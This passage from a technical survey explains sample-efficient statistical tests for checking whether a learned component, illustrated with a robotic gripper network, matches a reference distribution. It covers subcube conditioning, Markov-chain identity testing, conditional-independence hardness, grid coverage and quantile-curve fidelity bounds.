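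The number of samples Barbarik2 needs in the worst case grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If one solution is a million times as likely as another, the tester needs a huge number of restricted samples for the rarer one to appear. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) introduces Barbarik3, which avoids this by sorting outputs into buckets whose members have reference probabilities within a factor of two of one another. Barbarik3 first compares how often the sampler and the reference land in each bucket, then compares pairs of outputs within the same bucket, where neither is much rarer than the other under the reference. Its worst-case sample count grows in proportion to the number of bits in the output, whereas Barbarik2's could grow exponentially. In the paper's experiments, Barbarik3 needed at least 10 times fewer samples for one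 sampler and 450 times fewer for another.

A tester can rarely restrict a neural network to two chosen outputs, because the network has no formula to rewrite with that restriction. The tester can rerun the network until one of the two appears, but with a million equally likely cells, each restricted sample takes about 500,000 runs. An engineer could ask a language model to choose between two given answers, but it may not choose them in the same proportions as it would otherwise produce them.

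### Fixing part of the output

Restricting an output piece by piece is easier. If the output is a string of bits, the tester can fix the first few and let the sampler fill in the rest. The strings that match the fixed bits form a subcube. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses this access to estimate TV with an algorithm called CubeProbeEst, which applies the same averaging formula as above but estimates P(y) from samples instead of looking it up.

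For each output y drawn from the component, the algorithm factors the probability into a chain:

$$P(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{b}P(y_i\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where b is the number of bits. To estimate the i-th factor, it fixes the first i − 1 bits to their values in y and runs the sampler until bit i has taken its value in y a set number of times. An unlikely bit value takes many runs, but it also seldom occurs in y. Averaged over y, the number of runs is only twice the set number.

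Because the errors in the b factors partly cancel, each factor's relative error needs to be only √b times smaller than the error allowed for the product, rather than b times smaller as a cruder analysis would require. If the allowed error is ζ, each factor needs on the order of b/ζ² runs, so each output needs b²/ζ². The average needs about 1/ζ² outputs, so the total is on the order of b²/ζ⁴ runs, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper writes this as n²/ζ⁴, where n is the number of bits.

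Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested three samplers that randomly complete a partial ordering of tasks. Fixing a bit here means requiring one task to come before another. With ζ = 0.3, the algorithm used between 3.4 and 48 million samples on outputs of 11 to 41 bits. Every printed count is about 215 to 250 times b²/ζ⁴, so the formula predicts the growth well but its constant is large. Most of the estimated distances were below 0.3, and the sampler that usually came out closest to uniform had printed estimates from 0.0009 to 0.15. The guarantee allows an error of 0.3 in either direction, so it doesn't establish the samplers' ranking.

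The table compares the options for a 100-bit output, which has about 10³⁰ possible values. Constants are 1 unless the table gives another basis.

| Method | Accuracy in TV | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, exact match | rejects at 0.05 | 10¹⁷ |
| Plain sampling, estimated distance | within 0.05 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| CubeProbeEst | within 0.05 | 1.6 billion |
| CubeProbeEst, with the constant from the experiments | within 0.05 | 370 billion |
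| Known probabilities | within 0.05 | 738 |

Fixing bits therefore makes an otherwise impossible test possible, though it still takes many samples. It doesn't help with the gripper, because a million cells need only about 20 bits. CubeProbeEst would take about 15 billion samples for the gripper, while estimating the whole table from plain runs takes about 200 million, even to make a finer distinction.

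The algorithm also needs a reference with known probabilities and a self-reducible sampler, meaning one that can treat the problem left after some bits are fixed as a new input of the same kind. Autoregressive networks qualify because the tester can supply the beginning of an output and let the network continue. But a tester who can read the probability these networks compute for each piece gets P(y) from a single pass. CubeProbeEst is useful when the network's interface accepts a supplied beginning but hides the probabilities. Networks that produce the whole output at once don't accept a supplied beginning.

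### Known structure

Knowing how the parts of the output depend on one another can also reduce the number of samples needed. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. Suppose the gripper's second coordinate depends on the first, and the third depends only on the second. The full table has a million probabilities, but this structure needs only 99 for the first coordinate and 100 × 99 for each of the other two, or 19,899 in total.

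The tester can estimate these probabilities from plain runs, multiply them to get an approximate P(y), and apply the averaging formula on a computer. No more runs of the component are necessary. To see how many runs the estimates need, recall that KL divergence adds along a chain. Each free probability contributes about 1/(2m) to the average KL after m runs, so by Pinsker's inequality K of them lead to an average TV error of at most about

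$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{4m}}.$$

For an error of 0.05, m is 100 times K, so the full table takes 100 million runs and the chain takes 2 million. For 100 bits that each depend on at most two others, K is at most 400 and m is about 40,000, whereas plain sampling was infeasible. The approximation holds only if every combination of direct causes either occurs reasonably often or is too rare to matter.

Bun and colleagues list Bayesian networks among the classes with efficient tests, and they add two more. In one, the density is a low-degree polynomial. In the other, a decision tree divides the space into boxes by comparing individual coordinates with thresholds, and the density is constant within each box.

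The method starts from a weaker distance called fooling distance, which is the largest difference in probability over a chosen family of events instead of over all events. A tester can estimate the probabilities of every event in the family to within ε at once, using on the order of v/ε² samples. Here v is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that events in the family can separate in every possible way. For boxes in three dimensions v is 6, so with a constant of 1, about 2,400 runs are enough to tell whether the probability of landing in any box differs from the reference's by 0.05.

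For suitable classes of densities, a limited family of events is enough to measure the full TV. P and Q differ most in probability on the set of outputs where P's density exceeds Q's. If both densities are polynomials of degree d, so is their difference, and this set is the region where the difference is positive. In c coordinates, the family of such regions has a VC dimension on the order of $\binom{c+d}{d}$, and the sample count is that number divided by ε². If both densities come from decision trees with s nodes, overlaying the two trees' boxes gives at most s² pieces, and the sample count is on the order of s² log(cs)/ε². With three coordinates, ε = 0.05 and constants of 1, the count is about 14,000 runs for polynomials of degree four and about 650,000 for trees with 20 nodes.

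These results concern the number of samples, not computing time, and searching a family for the worst event can be very slow. Bun and colleagues give faster tests for some cases with yes-or-no variables. For degree-two polynomials, the running time is the number of variables raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε⁹, which is on the order of a billion at ε = 0.1.

All of these methods require both the reference's distribution and the component's own distribution to have the structure. An engineer can build the structure into the network. For example, if the part that predicts the third coordinate receives only the grasp setting and the second coordinate, the chain structure holds for any weights. A network can also output the coefficients of a polynomial density. But training a standard network on data from a decision-tree reference doesn't guarantee that its density is a tree of any known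 size. A network with the structure built in often has readable probabilities, so the 738-run method can be used.

The weaker distance remains valid when the structural assumption fails. A pass then shows that no event in the chosen family differs much in probability, which may be all that a proof uses. *Testable Testing* (2026) replaces a TV test that needs many samples with a test of only the events its later steps depend on. For the gripper, the family has to include every event that a later stage could turn into an accident.

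### Many simulated samples for a few real ones

Runs of a physical gripper cost far more than runs of a simulator. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, study how far simulated samples can replace real ones. Their tester has two simulators and a small set of real outputs, and has to decide which simulator's distribution the real outputs follow. If the two distributions are at least ε apart, the number of simulated samples from each, N, and the number of real ones, m, have to satisfy roughly

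$$N\,m\ \ge\ (\text{number of samples for an exact-match test})^2,$$

with m at least on the order of 1/ε² and N at least the exact-match number. The formula holds for several families of distributions, including those over n cells in which no cell is much more likely than the average. For arbitrary distributions over n cells, the trade-off is more complicated.

For a million cells and a TV distance of 0.05, an exact-match test takes 100,000 samples if the constant is 1, so the number of runs of each simulator times the number of real runs has to be about 10¹⁰. With 10 million runs of each simulator, 1,000 real runs are enough. With 100 million, which is enough to learn both distributions, the number of real runs needed falls to about 100. A simple way to decide between the simulators is to count how often the real and simulated outputs fall in each cell and choose the simulator whose frequencies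 have the smaller sum of squared differences from the real ones.

The saving depends on having a simulator for both possibilities. When the alternative to the reference is any distribution at distance ε, the earlier closeness bound still requires at least 100,000 runs of the component, however many times the engineers run the simulator. A trained network can serve as one of the two simulators, since running it usually takes little compute. The engineers could test whether the physical gripper behaves like the physics model or like the network. They could also simulate a specific fault, such as a worn finger pad, and use a few hundred real grasps to check for it. If the gripper matches neither simulator, the test still returns one of them, and its error rates no longer apply.

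## Choosing inputs when they can be listed

The tests so far compare the gripper network with its reference at one grasp setting. The engineers need a statement about all 100 settings, and they can make a weak one or a strong one. Let f_x be the reference's distribution at setting x, f̂_x the component's, and μ(x) the probability of x in the input distribution. The average claim is

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\mathrm{TV}(f_x,\hat f_x)\le\varepsilon .$$

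The worst-case claim is that TV(f_x, f̂_x) ≤ ε at every setting x.

If the 100 settings are equally likely, an average TV of 0.01 could mean that the network has a TV of 0.01 at every setting, or that it copies 99 settings perfectly and has a TV of 1 at the other. In general, an average of A allows a TV of up to A/μ(x) at setting x, so it guarantees least about rare settings. An average of 0.01 still means that at most 20 of the 100 settings can have a TV of 0.05 or more. The averaged bound for composed systems needs only the average claim, provided μ is the distribution of inputs that the reference's upstream part produces.

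### One test for the average

The tester can check the average claim with a single identity test on pairs of an input and an output. For each run, the tester draws a setting x from μ, runs the component and records the pair (x, y). The pair has probability μ(x)f̂(y|x) under the component and μ(x)f(y|x) under the reference, so the ℓ1 distance between the two distributions of pairs is

$$\sum_x\sum_y \big|\mu(x)\hat f(y|x)-\mu(x)f(y|x)\big|=\sum_x\mu(x)\,\|\hat f_x-f_x\|_1 ,$$

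which is the average ℓ1 distance. For the gripper there are 100 × 1,000,000 = 10⁸ possible pairs. The identity formula √n/ε² with n = 10⁸ and an ℓ1 distance of 0.1 (a TV of 0.05) gives 10⁶ runs, without constants or logarithms. Run counts in the rest of this section also use ℓ1 distance unless they mention TV.

The tester has to keep each output together with its setting. Suppose the network swaps the poses for two equally likely settings. If the tester pooled the outputs without their settings, this network would look perfect.

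The tester also needs repeated runs at the same input. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (Aliakbarpour and Silwal, 2019) gives an example that applies directly to neural networks. Suppose the reference spreads its output uniformly over all the cells, while the component has a fixed output for each input, chosen at random from the cells. One run at each input then looks exactly like data from the reference. A second run at the same input reveals the difference, because the component repeats its first output.

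Repeats are unnecessary if all the sources of data deviate from the reference in the same direction. Aliakbarpour and Silwal assume that, for each output, the sources' probabilities are either all at least the reference's or all at most the reference's. An identity test then needs only √n/ε² samples, with about one from each source. Engineers could therefore test 100,000 copies of a gripper once each, at the same setting and against the same reference distribution. The assumption is reasonable for a design fault that all the copies share, but not for wear that affects each copy differently.

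### A test at every input

For the worst-case claim, the tester performs an identity test at each of the 100 settings. The same formula gives 10⁵ runs per test, so the 100 tests take 10⁷ runs, ten times as many as the average claim requires.

The tester must also correct for running many tests. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a component that matches the reference, 100 independent tests will reject it at least once 99.4% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% for each setting. The chance of any false rejection is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For a uniform reference, the normal approximation behind Kipnis's formula gives about 698,000 runs per setting instead of 465,000, or 70 million in total.

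The chance of missing a bad component needs no correction. If the network is wrong at setting 17, the test at that setting has to detect the error, and the other 99 tests can only increase the chance of rejection.

Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction to maintain the limit on false passes, as with a list of kernels, but a good component has to pass at all 100 settings. With 95% power at each setting, it would do so only 0.6% of the time. In the drop-rate example, with a reference rate of 10% and a margin of 0.05, a perfect component needed about 500 runs for a 95% chance of passing at one setting. It needs about 1,000 runs at each setting for the same chance of passing at all 100.

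Deriving the worst-case claim from the average would take a very large number of runs. Ruling out a distance of 0.1 at any one of 100 equally likely settings would require showing that the average is below 0.001. The test on pairs would then need 10¹⁰ runs, a thousand times as many as testing each setting separately.

Testing the average claim no longer saves runs when the test has to tolerate small differences. The main term in Canonne and colleagues' upper bound is proportional to the number of cells, and the 100 settings have 10⁸ cells in total whether the tester uses one test or 100. If the tolerance is half the margin and the constants are 1, the bound is about 2.5 billion runs for either claim.

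If the tester can look up the component's and the reference's probabilities, testing either claim takes little computation. With the scoring method from the previous section, 600 random pairs give a 95% upper bound on the average TV that is 0.05 above the estimate. For the worst-case claim, 600 runs at each setting, or 60,000 in total, give an equally tight bound on the largest TV.

### Choosing inputs or receiving them at random

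A tester who can choose the inputs can check the average claim with fewer runs. *Testing Properties of Collections of Distributions* (Levi, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2013) distinguishes the query model, in which the tester chooses an input and receives an output for it, from the sampling model, in which the tester receives input-output pairs whose inputs are random.

They study whether all the rows of a stochastic map are equal to one another, without a reference. For the gripper, this would show whether the network's output depends on the grasp setting at all. With m inputs and n outputs, they prove that the sampling model requires at least on the order of √(nm) samples, so the cost must grow with the number of inputs. Diakonikolas and Kane later found the best possible order in both models:

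$$\text{random inputs: }\max\left(\frac{\sqrt{nm}}{\varepsilon^2},\frac{n^{2/3}m^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}\right),\qquad \text{chosen inputs: }\max\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon^2},\frac{n^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}}\right).$$

For the gripper's 100 settings and million cells at ε = 0.1, these come to 1,000,000 and about 215,000. The formula for chosen inputs does not include the number of inputs.

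For example, two networks can both have an average ℓ1 distance of 0.1 from the reference over 100 settings. If the first is off by 0.1 at every setting, the tester can detect the error at any one of them with 100,000 runs. The second might be off by 1 at ten settings and match the reference at the other 90. Detecting an error of 1 takes only 1,000 runs per setting, but the tester has to try 25 different random settings for a 95% chance of including a bad one, which takes 25,000 runs in total.

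Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm covers the cases in between by working in rounds. Each round tests about 2.4 times as many randomly chosen inputs as the previous one, but looks for errors twice as large. They compare each row with the average of all the rows, but comparing each row with the reference's row also works. Doubling the error size then cuts the runs needed per input to a quarter, so each round needs fewer runs than the one before, and the total stays on the order of √n/ε².

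A tester who receives random settings can't put 100,000 runs on one of them. Spreading the runs over 100 settings makes the evidence at each setting much weaker, and combining the evidence across settings recovers only part of the loss. The table gives the number of runs needed to detect an ℓ1 distance of 0.1. It assumes 100 equally likely settings and a reference with a formula, and sets every constant to 1.

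| Claim | Settings arrive at random | Tester chooses settings |
|---|---|---|
| Close on average | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Close at every setting | 10 million | 10 million |

Choosing the settings doesn't help with the worst-case claim here because the settings are equally likely, so random draws already cover them evenly. But if one setting had a probability of only 10⁻⁴, a tester drawing at random would need about a billion runs to see it 100,000 times, while choosing the settings would still take only 10 million runs.

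### Inputs along a trajectory

Sometimes the tester can neither choose the inputs nor draw them independently. Suppose a system has 100 states, and the component determines the probability of each next state from the current one. A log of the running system is a single long sequence in which each output becomes the next input. If the next state depends only on the current one, the sequence is a Markov chain.

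Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, give a test that compares one such log with a known reference chain. The reference has to be ergodic, which means that after some fixed number of steps it could be in any state, wherever it started. The share of time it spends in each state then settles to a fixed value π(i), the stationary probability of state i. For a log of m states, the test has four steps:

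1. Calculate π from the reference. The expected number of visits to state i is (m − 1)π(i), not counting the last state in the log.
2. Count the actual visits. Fail the component if any state's count differs from the expected number by more than half of that number.
3. For each state, collect the states that came immediately after it.
4. Run an identity test on each state's collection, comparing it with the reference's row for that state. Fail the component if any of these tests rejects.

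The collections in step 3 behave like independent samples, because each time the chain is in state i, it draws the next state afresh from row i. However, the number of visits depends on where the chain went, so selecting logs by the number of visits would break this independence. Wolfer and Kontorovich avoid this in their proof by using only the first ½(m − 1)π(i) transitions out of each state i, a number fixed in advance.

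Because of step 2, they don't have to assume anything about the component beyond the Markov property. A network that gets stuck in a few states, for example, fails on its visit counts. The required length of the log depends only on the reference, so engineers can calculate it before they collect any data. With d states, an ℓ1 distance of ε at the worst state, and logarithmic factors left out, it is on the order of

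$$\frac{1}{\pi_\star}\max\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon^2},\;t_{\mathrm{mix}}\right).$$

Here π⋆ is the stationary probability of the rarest state. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the reference is within TV distance 1/4 of its stationary distribution from any starting state.

With 100 states and ε = 0.1, each state needs √100/0.01 = 1,000 visits. This takes about 10⁵ transitions if all the states are equally common, and 10⁷ if one state has a stationary probability of 10⁻⁴. The mixing time matters only if it is longer than 1,000 steps. The actual requirement is higher, because the logarithm in the theorem alone multiplies these figures by about ten for error rates of 5%. By the same calculation, learning every row would take ten times as many transitions, or 10⁶ for equally common states.

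Wolfer and Kontorovich prove that the rarest state determines how many transitions a tester needs. They construct a reference and a set of faulty chains that behave identically in every state except a rare one, where the faulty chains have the random errors of Paninski's construction. Only visits to the rare state help the tester distinguish the faulty chains from the reference, and the tester needs on the order of √d/ε² of them. Each visit takes about 1/π⋆ steps, so any test needs at least about √d/(ε²π⋆) transitions for this reference.

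There is also a lower bound of about d × t_mix. The proof uses a chain that moves slowly between regions. A third of its states form a core, and each core state has two side states that the chain can reach only through it. A log shorter than this bound can easily miss half the core, and a fault in a missed region won't appear in the log.

These bounds apply to the hardest references. Wolfer and Kontorovich also give a version that replaces √d with the 2/3-norm of each row. If every state leads to four others with equal probability, and all 100 states are equally common, the figure falls from 100,000 transitions to 20,000.

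Testers can often test rare states without waiting for the system to reach them. A network that runs on a computer accepts any state as input, so testers can start it 1,000 times in each of the 100 states. This takes 10⁵ transitions, however rare some of the states are in operation. The trajectory test is for physical systems that testers can't reset and for existing logs.

### Tests for symmetric chains

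The first sample-complexity bounds for testing Markov chains used a different distance. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, consider chains in which moving from i to j is as likely as moving from j to i. Such a chain spends equal time in every state if it can reach them all. For two chains with transition probabilities P and Q, they define the distance as

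$$D=1-\rho,$$

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries √(P_ij Q_ij). For symmetric chains, a log of about 1/D steps is enough to tell two known chains apart, up to a factor of log d. To test an unknown chain against a known one, they need about d/D steps plus a term close to the hitting time, the longest average time the reference takes to get from one state to another.

D can be very small even when the chains differ a lot in some states. Daskalakis and colleagues give an example with seven states, split into a group of four and a group of three. Both chains move at random within a group but never between groups. They are identical in the group of three. In the group of four, one chain can move from any state to any other, while the other can move only around a square. The rows for those four states differ by a TV of 1/3, but D is 0. A log that starts in the group of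 three can't be used to tell the chains apart, however long it is.

For symmetric chains, D is never larger than the average TV over the states, so it can't support a worst-case claim. D is appropriate when engineers care only whether someone watching the system could notice the difference. If they need a proof that covers every state, they have to use Wolfer and Kontorovich's distance.

The two tests need a similar number of steps when errors are spread evenly. Suppose the reference moves to each of 100 states with equal probability, and each of the component's probabilities is either 10% too high or 10% too low. The ℓ1 distance is 0.1 in every row and D is about 0.00125. The formula d/D gives 80,000 steps, close to the 100,000 from Wolfer and Kontorovich's formula.

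Later work removed some of the restrictions, but needs many more steps to detect small errors. *Testing Markov Chains without Hitting* (2019) removes the dependence on hitting time by dividing the states into groups that are well connected internally and testing each group separately. Its bound is on the order of d/D⁴, or about 4 × 10¹³ steps in the example. The hitting time there is only 100 steps, so the older test is much better. The newer bound helps only when some states take extremely long to reach and D is fairly large.

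*Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) extends this method from symmetric chains to reversible ones, in which the long-run traffic from i to j equals the traffic from j to i. Its bound is 1/(D⁴π⋆), again without logarithms. The method requires the two chains' stationary probabilities to differ by a relative error of at most D/2 in every state, which would be hard to check for a trained network. Many physical processes also aren't reversible. For example, a gripper's pads wear down but don't recover.

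Fried and Wolfer also describe progress on the worst-case distance. A 2021 result gives the number of observations needed in terms of the time a chain takes to visit every state k times. It applies to every chain that can get from any state to any other, including those that cycle with a fixed period and so never settle to their stationary distribution.

### When the deployment inputs change

An average claim holds for the distribution of inputs in the test, and the system may use different ones after deployment. Let ν(x) be the probability of input x in deployment. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, so that ν(x) ≤ cμ(x) for every x, then

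$$\sum_x\nu(x)\,\mathrm{TV}(f_x,\hat f_x)\;\le\;c\sum_x\mu(x)\,\mathrm{TV}(f_x,\hat f_x).$$

The average error therefore grows by at most a factor of c. Suppose the engineers test the gripper on 100 equally likely settings and find an average TV of at most 0.001. In deployment, the planner uses only five of those settings, equally often. Each is now 20 times as likely, so the average TV could be as high as 0.02 if all the network's errors are at those five settings.

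The factor c gives a poor bound when a very rare input becomes more common but stays rare. If a setting's share rises from one grasp in a million to one in a thousand, c is about 1,000 and the bound is useless. But only about 0.001 of the probability has moved, and the TV at any setting is at most 1, so the average can rise by at most about 0.001. In general, the average rises by at most the TV between μ and ν.

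Neither bound usefully limits the error at an input that the test never included. If a share τ of the deployment inputs is new and the rest satisfy the limit c, the average error is at most τ plus c times the tested average. If 1% of the inputs are new, τ adds 0.01 to this bound, which is ten times the margin of 0.001 that the proof for ten grasps allows.

Engineers who expect the inputs to change can require a smaller average in the test. With c = 2, keeping the average ℓ1 distance in deployment below 0.1 requires a tested average below 0.05, so the test on random pairs takes 4 million runs instead of 1 million. Once c is a little over 3, that test takes as many runs as testing every setting separately, which is 10 million. Testing every setting is the better choice for larger changes because its worst-case claim holds for any distribution over the 100 settings.

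The deployed system can also check whether the limit c still holds just by logging how often it uses each setting. This takes far less data than measuring the network's error again.

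## Testing over a continuous range of inputs

The list of 100 grasp settings simplifies a real gripper, whose finger opening and grip force can each take any value in a range. A network that reads camera images has more possible inputs than anyone could list. When a tester draws inputs at random from a continuous range, the same input practically never comes up twice, so the tester sees only one output for each input. A single output reveals very little about the distribution it came from.

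### Why one run per input is not enough

Suppose the engineers have two logs, one from the network and one from the physics simulator, and each record gives a grasp setting and whether the object dropped. Testing whether the two maps are equal is then a test of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, also knowing the first does not help predict the second. If the engineers merge the logs and label each record with its source, the maps are equal exactly when the outcome is independent of the label given the setting.

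*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that conditional independence cannot be tested without further assumptions when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution where conditional independence holds, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution where conditional independence fails. The test is therefore no better at detecting conditional dependence than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This is true for any sample size, even if all the variables are known to be bounded.

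A difference between the logs can always have an explanation other than a difference between the maps. Suppose the network drops 15% of objects at every setting and the simulator drops 10%. The same logs could come from a single map whose drop rate depends on a fine detail of the setting, such as its digits beyond the tenth decimal place. Some patterns of digits would give a rate of 15% and the others 10%, and the network's log would happen to contain almost only 15% settings. The maps would then be equal, and rejecting would be an error. Because no setting occurs twice, for any test, some pattern of digits would make it reject about as often as it does when the network really is worse. A test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time therefore has power of at most 5%.

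The result doesn't depend on the difference being small. Shah and Peters show that some distributions without conditional independence are at a TV distance of at least 1/24 from every bounded continuous distribution that has it. However, the inputs must be continuous. Shah and Peters note that with only two possible inputs, a tester can run an ordinary test at each. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) limits the result to distributions in which no single input has positive probability.

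Shah and Peters assume that each record's label is random, but engineers usually fix the length of each log in advance. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the same limit on power applies to two logs of fixed length.

Engineers who can run the reference on the same inputs as the network avoid this problem, because the map that produced an output then can't be identified from the inputs. Shah and Peters point out that conditional independence is testable when one of the conditional distributions is known. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) attributes the difficulty entirely to estimating how the outputs depend on the input. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists other assumptions that restore power, including a known parametric model, limits on the shape of the distributions,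 and smoothness.

Even when the reference is known, one run per input isn't enough to justify passing a network, because a network with a fixed output at each input can look just like a random reference, as an earlier example showed. Suppose the reference drops 10% of objects at every setting, while a faulty network always drops the object at 10% of settings, which form a very fine pattern, and never drops it at the rest. The faulty network's average TV from the reference is 0.18, so an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 must pass it at most 5% of the time. With one run per setting, its results look almost the same as a perfect network's, so the test can pass a perfect network hardly more often. The fault matters if the system retries a failed grasp at the same setting, because the reference would usually succeed on the second attempt, while this network would always fail again.

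Repeated runs expose the fault because two runs of the reference at the same setting agree only 82% of the time. If the component's two runs agree at each of 16 settings in a row, the tester can reject equality at the 5% level. A tester who can choose an input and run the component on it many times can apply any of the earlier tests at that input. The remaining problem is to draw a conclusion about the inputs between the tested ones.

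### Covering the range with a grid

The tester can fill the gaps between tested inputs by assuming that neither map changes quickly. Scale every input coordinate to run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose each map's output distribution changes by at most L in TV per unit of distance. If every input x is within r of a grid point g, the triangle inequality gives

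$$\mathrm{TV}(f_x,\hat f_x)\le \mathrm{TV}(f_x,f_g)+\mathrm{TV}(f_g,\hat f_g)+\mathrm{TV}(\hat f_g,\hat f_x)\le \mathrm{TV}(f_g,\hat f_g)+2Lr .$$

With L = 1 and an allowance of 0.05 for the gaps, r can be at most 0.025. Grid points can then be 0.05 apart, so each coordinate takes 20 values. The grid needs 400 points for two coordinates, 8,000 for three and 64 million for six. These counts also depend on how the engineers measure distance. If L limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the corners of each grid cell are farther from its centre, and the same kind of grid needs about 43,000 points in three dimensions and 14 billion in six.

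Each point also needs its own test. Suppose the engineers test only the drop rate, with a reference rate of 10% and an overall margin of 0.10, half of it reserved for the gaps between grid points. Each point then needs roughly 1,500 runs, or 12 million in total, for a perfect network to have a 95% chance of passing at all 8,000 points. That is feasible in simulation, but six coordinates would require well over 100 billion runs. At the margin of 0.001 for ten grasps, again with half for the gaps, even three coordinates would require 8 billion grid points.

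In return, the grid supports a worst-case claim for every input in the range, if L is correct. But L = 1 is a strict condition. If the resting position has a standard deviation of 10 mm in one direction, as in an earlier example, L = 1 means that its mean can move at most 25 mm as the fingers go from fully closed to fully open. For a deterministic network, no finite L is valid unless the network's output is constant, because any change in the output gives a TV of 1.

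Engineers can use a network's weights to calculate an upper limit on how fast its output changes as its input changes. Each layer has a largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two inputs, and the limit is the product of these factors. This limit can be far too high. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a limit of 1,024, even if no input makes all ten do so at once. With an L of 1,024 for the network and 1 for the reference, a grid in three dimensions would need about a trillion points. Engineers can instead build the network from layers that never stretch differences, which keeps the product at 1 or below.

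Estimating L from runs of the network doesn't give an upper limit, because the steepest change may lie between the inputs the tester tried. The reference can also have jumps, for instance at the grip force where an object starts to slip. The tester then needs a separate grid on each side of the jump and has to know where the jump is in both maps.

### Sampling inputs at random

Without any assumption about L, a tester can still support a weaker claim, that few inputs are bad. An input is bad if the TV there is at or beyond the margin. If at least 1% of inputs were bad, the chance that 299 random inputs would include none of them would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who finds no bad input among 299 can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. The number of tests needed does not depend on how many coordinates the input has. To allow one bad input in the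 sample, the tester needs 473 inputs for the same claim.

Even if only 1% of inputs are bad, they can fill a large region. In three dimensions, they could fill a cube that spans 22% of each coordinate's range, and in six dimensions, one that spans 46%. The claim also holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs.

The result also bounds the average TV. If the TV is below ε on all but a share s of the inputs, the average is below ε + s. At the margin of 0.001 for ten grasps, the engineers could set ε and s to 0.0005 each, which would require testing 5,990 random inputs without finding one where the TV reaches ε.

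These calculations assume that the tester can tell for certain whether an input is bad. In practice, the tester can run each input only a finite number of times, so any verdict can be wrong. False passes make little difference here. If an equivalence test passes a bad input at most 5% of the time, 299 passes show that fewer than 1.05% of inputs are bad, rather than fewer than 1%.

False failures are a bigger problem, as they were with 100 settings. In the drop-rate example, with a margin of 0.05, a perfect network needs roughly 1,200 runs per input, or about 360,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of passing at all 299 inputs.

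### Quantile curves

A single pass or fail at each input also discards information about how large the errors are. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate the whole distribution of the error over random inputs. Their curve gives, for any share τ, an upper bound on the error that holds for at least that share of inputs. They construct it in two steps:

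1. At each sampled input, calculate a confidence set for the true output distribution, and take the largest distance from the simulator's output to any distribution in that set. This is an upper bound on the error at that input.
2. Sort the upper bounds and read off a point slightly above the share of interest.

The tester has to read the curve at a slightly higher point because some of the upper bounds are too low. Suppose the tester wants to bound the error for 90% of inputs, and each upper bound is correct with probability 95%. The worst 10% of inputs have errors of at least some unknown value t. On average, at least 95% of the upper bounds for those inputs are correct, and are therefore at least t. This means that, on average, at least 9.5% of all the upper bounds reach t, so the value that 90.5% of them fall below is high enough. In general, to bound the error for a fraction τ of inputs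 with upper bounds that are correct with average probability γ, the tester reads the curve at γτ + 1 − γ.

Raising γ reduces this shift but widens every confidence set. Iyengar and colleagues therefore use a higher γ where they have more data. With n outputs at an input, they set γ to 1 − n^(−1/3), which is 0.87 for 500 outputs.

The study used the method to compare people's answers to 235 World Values Survey questions with answers that language models generated for simulated respondents. Each question had up to 500 human answers and 200 simulated answers. The answers were mapped to a scale from −1 to 1, and error was the squared difference between the human and simulated means. GPT-4o had the lowest curve throughout. GPT-5 mini was close behind but did badly on a few questions, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 235B were worse. All four did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions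 but poorly on the hardest ones.

The full survey has up to 96,220 respondents per question, so Iyengar and colleagues could compare their curves with nearly exact ones. The curve was far too high with 50 human answers per question and much closer with 500, because their formula for the confidence sets gives a mean answer a margin of error of about 0.28 with 50 answers and 0.11 with 500.

The published curves use the simple shift, which becomes exact only as the number of questions approaches infinity. The paper's theorem for a finite number adds large corrections. For 235 questions and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the largest of all the upper bounds covers about 89% of questions. The argument that gave the figure of 299 inputs guarantees about 98.5% for that one point. The theorem is weaker because it covers every point on the curve at once and uses general inequalities that Iyengar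 and colleagues acknowledge are often conservative for small samples.

The method works with any continuous measure of error, so the engineers could use TV. For the drop rate, they would use the same upper confidence bound as in an ordinary equivalence test. For the million resting poses, the paper's confidence set would need about 3.5 billion runs at each input to estimate the TV to within 0.05. The curve accounts for the uncertainty at each input but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed there.

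### Tests that combine neighbouring inputs

Other tests use as few as one run of the network per input and combine the results from similar inputs. *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels* (Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf, 2020) extends the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) in this way. The test needs the gradient of the reference's log density with respect to the output, at any input. In the simplest version, the tester calculates the KSD score for each pair of runs, multiplies it by the similarity of the two inputs, and averages the products.

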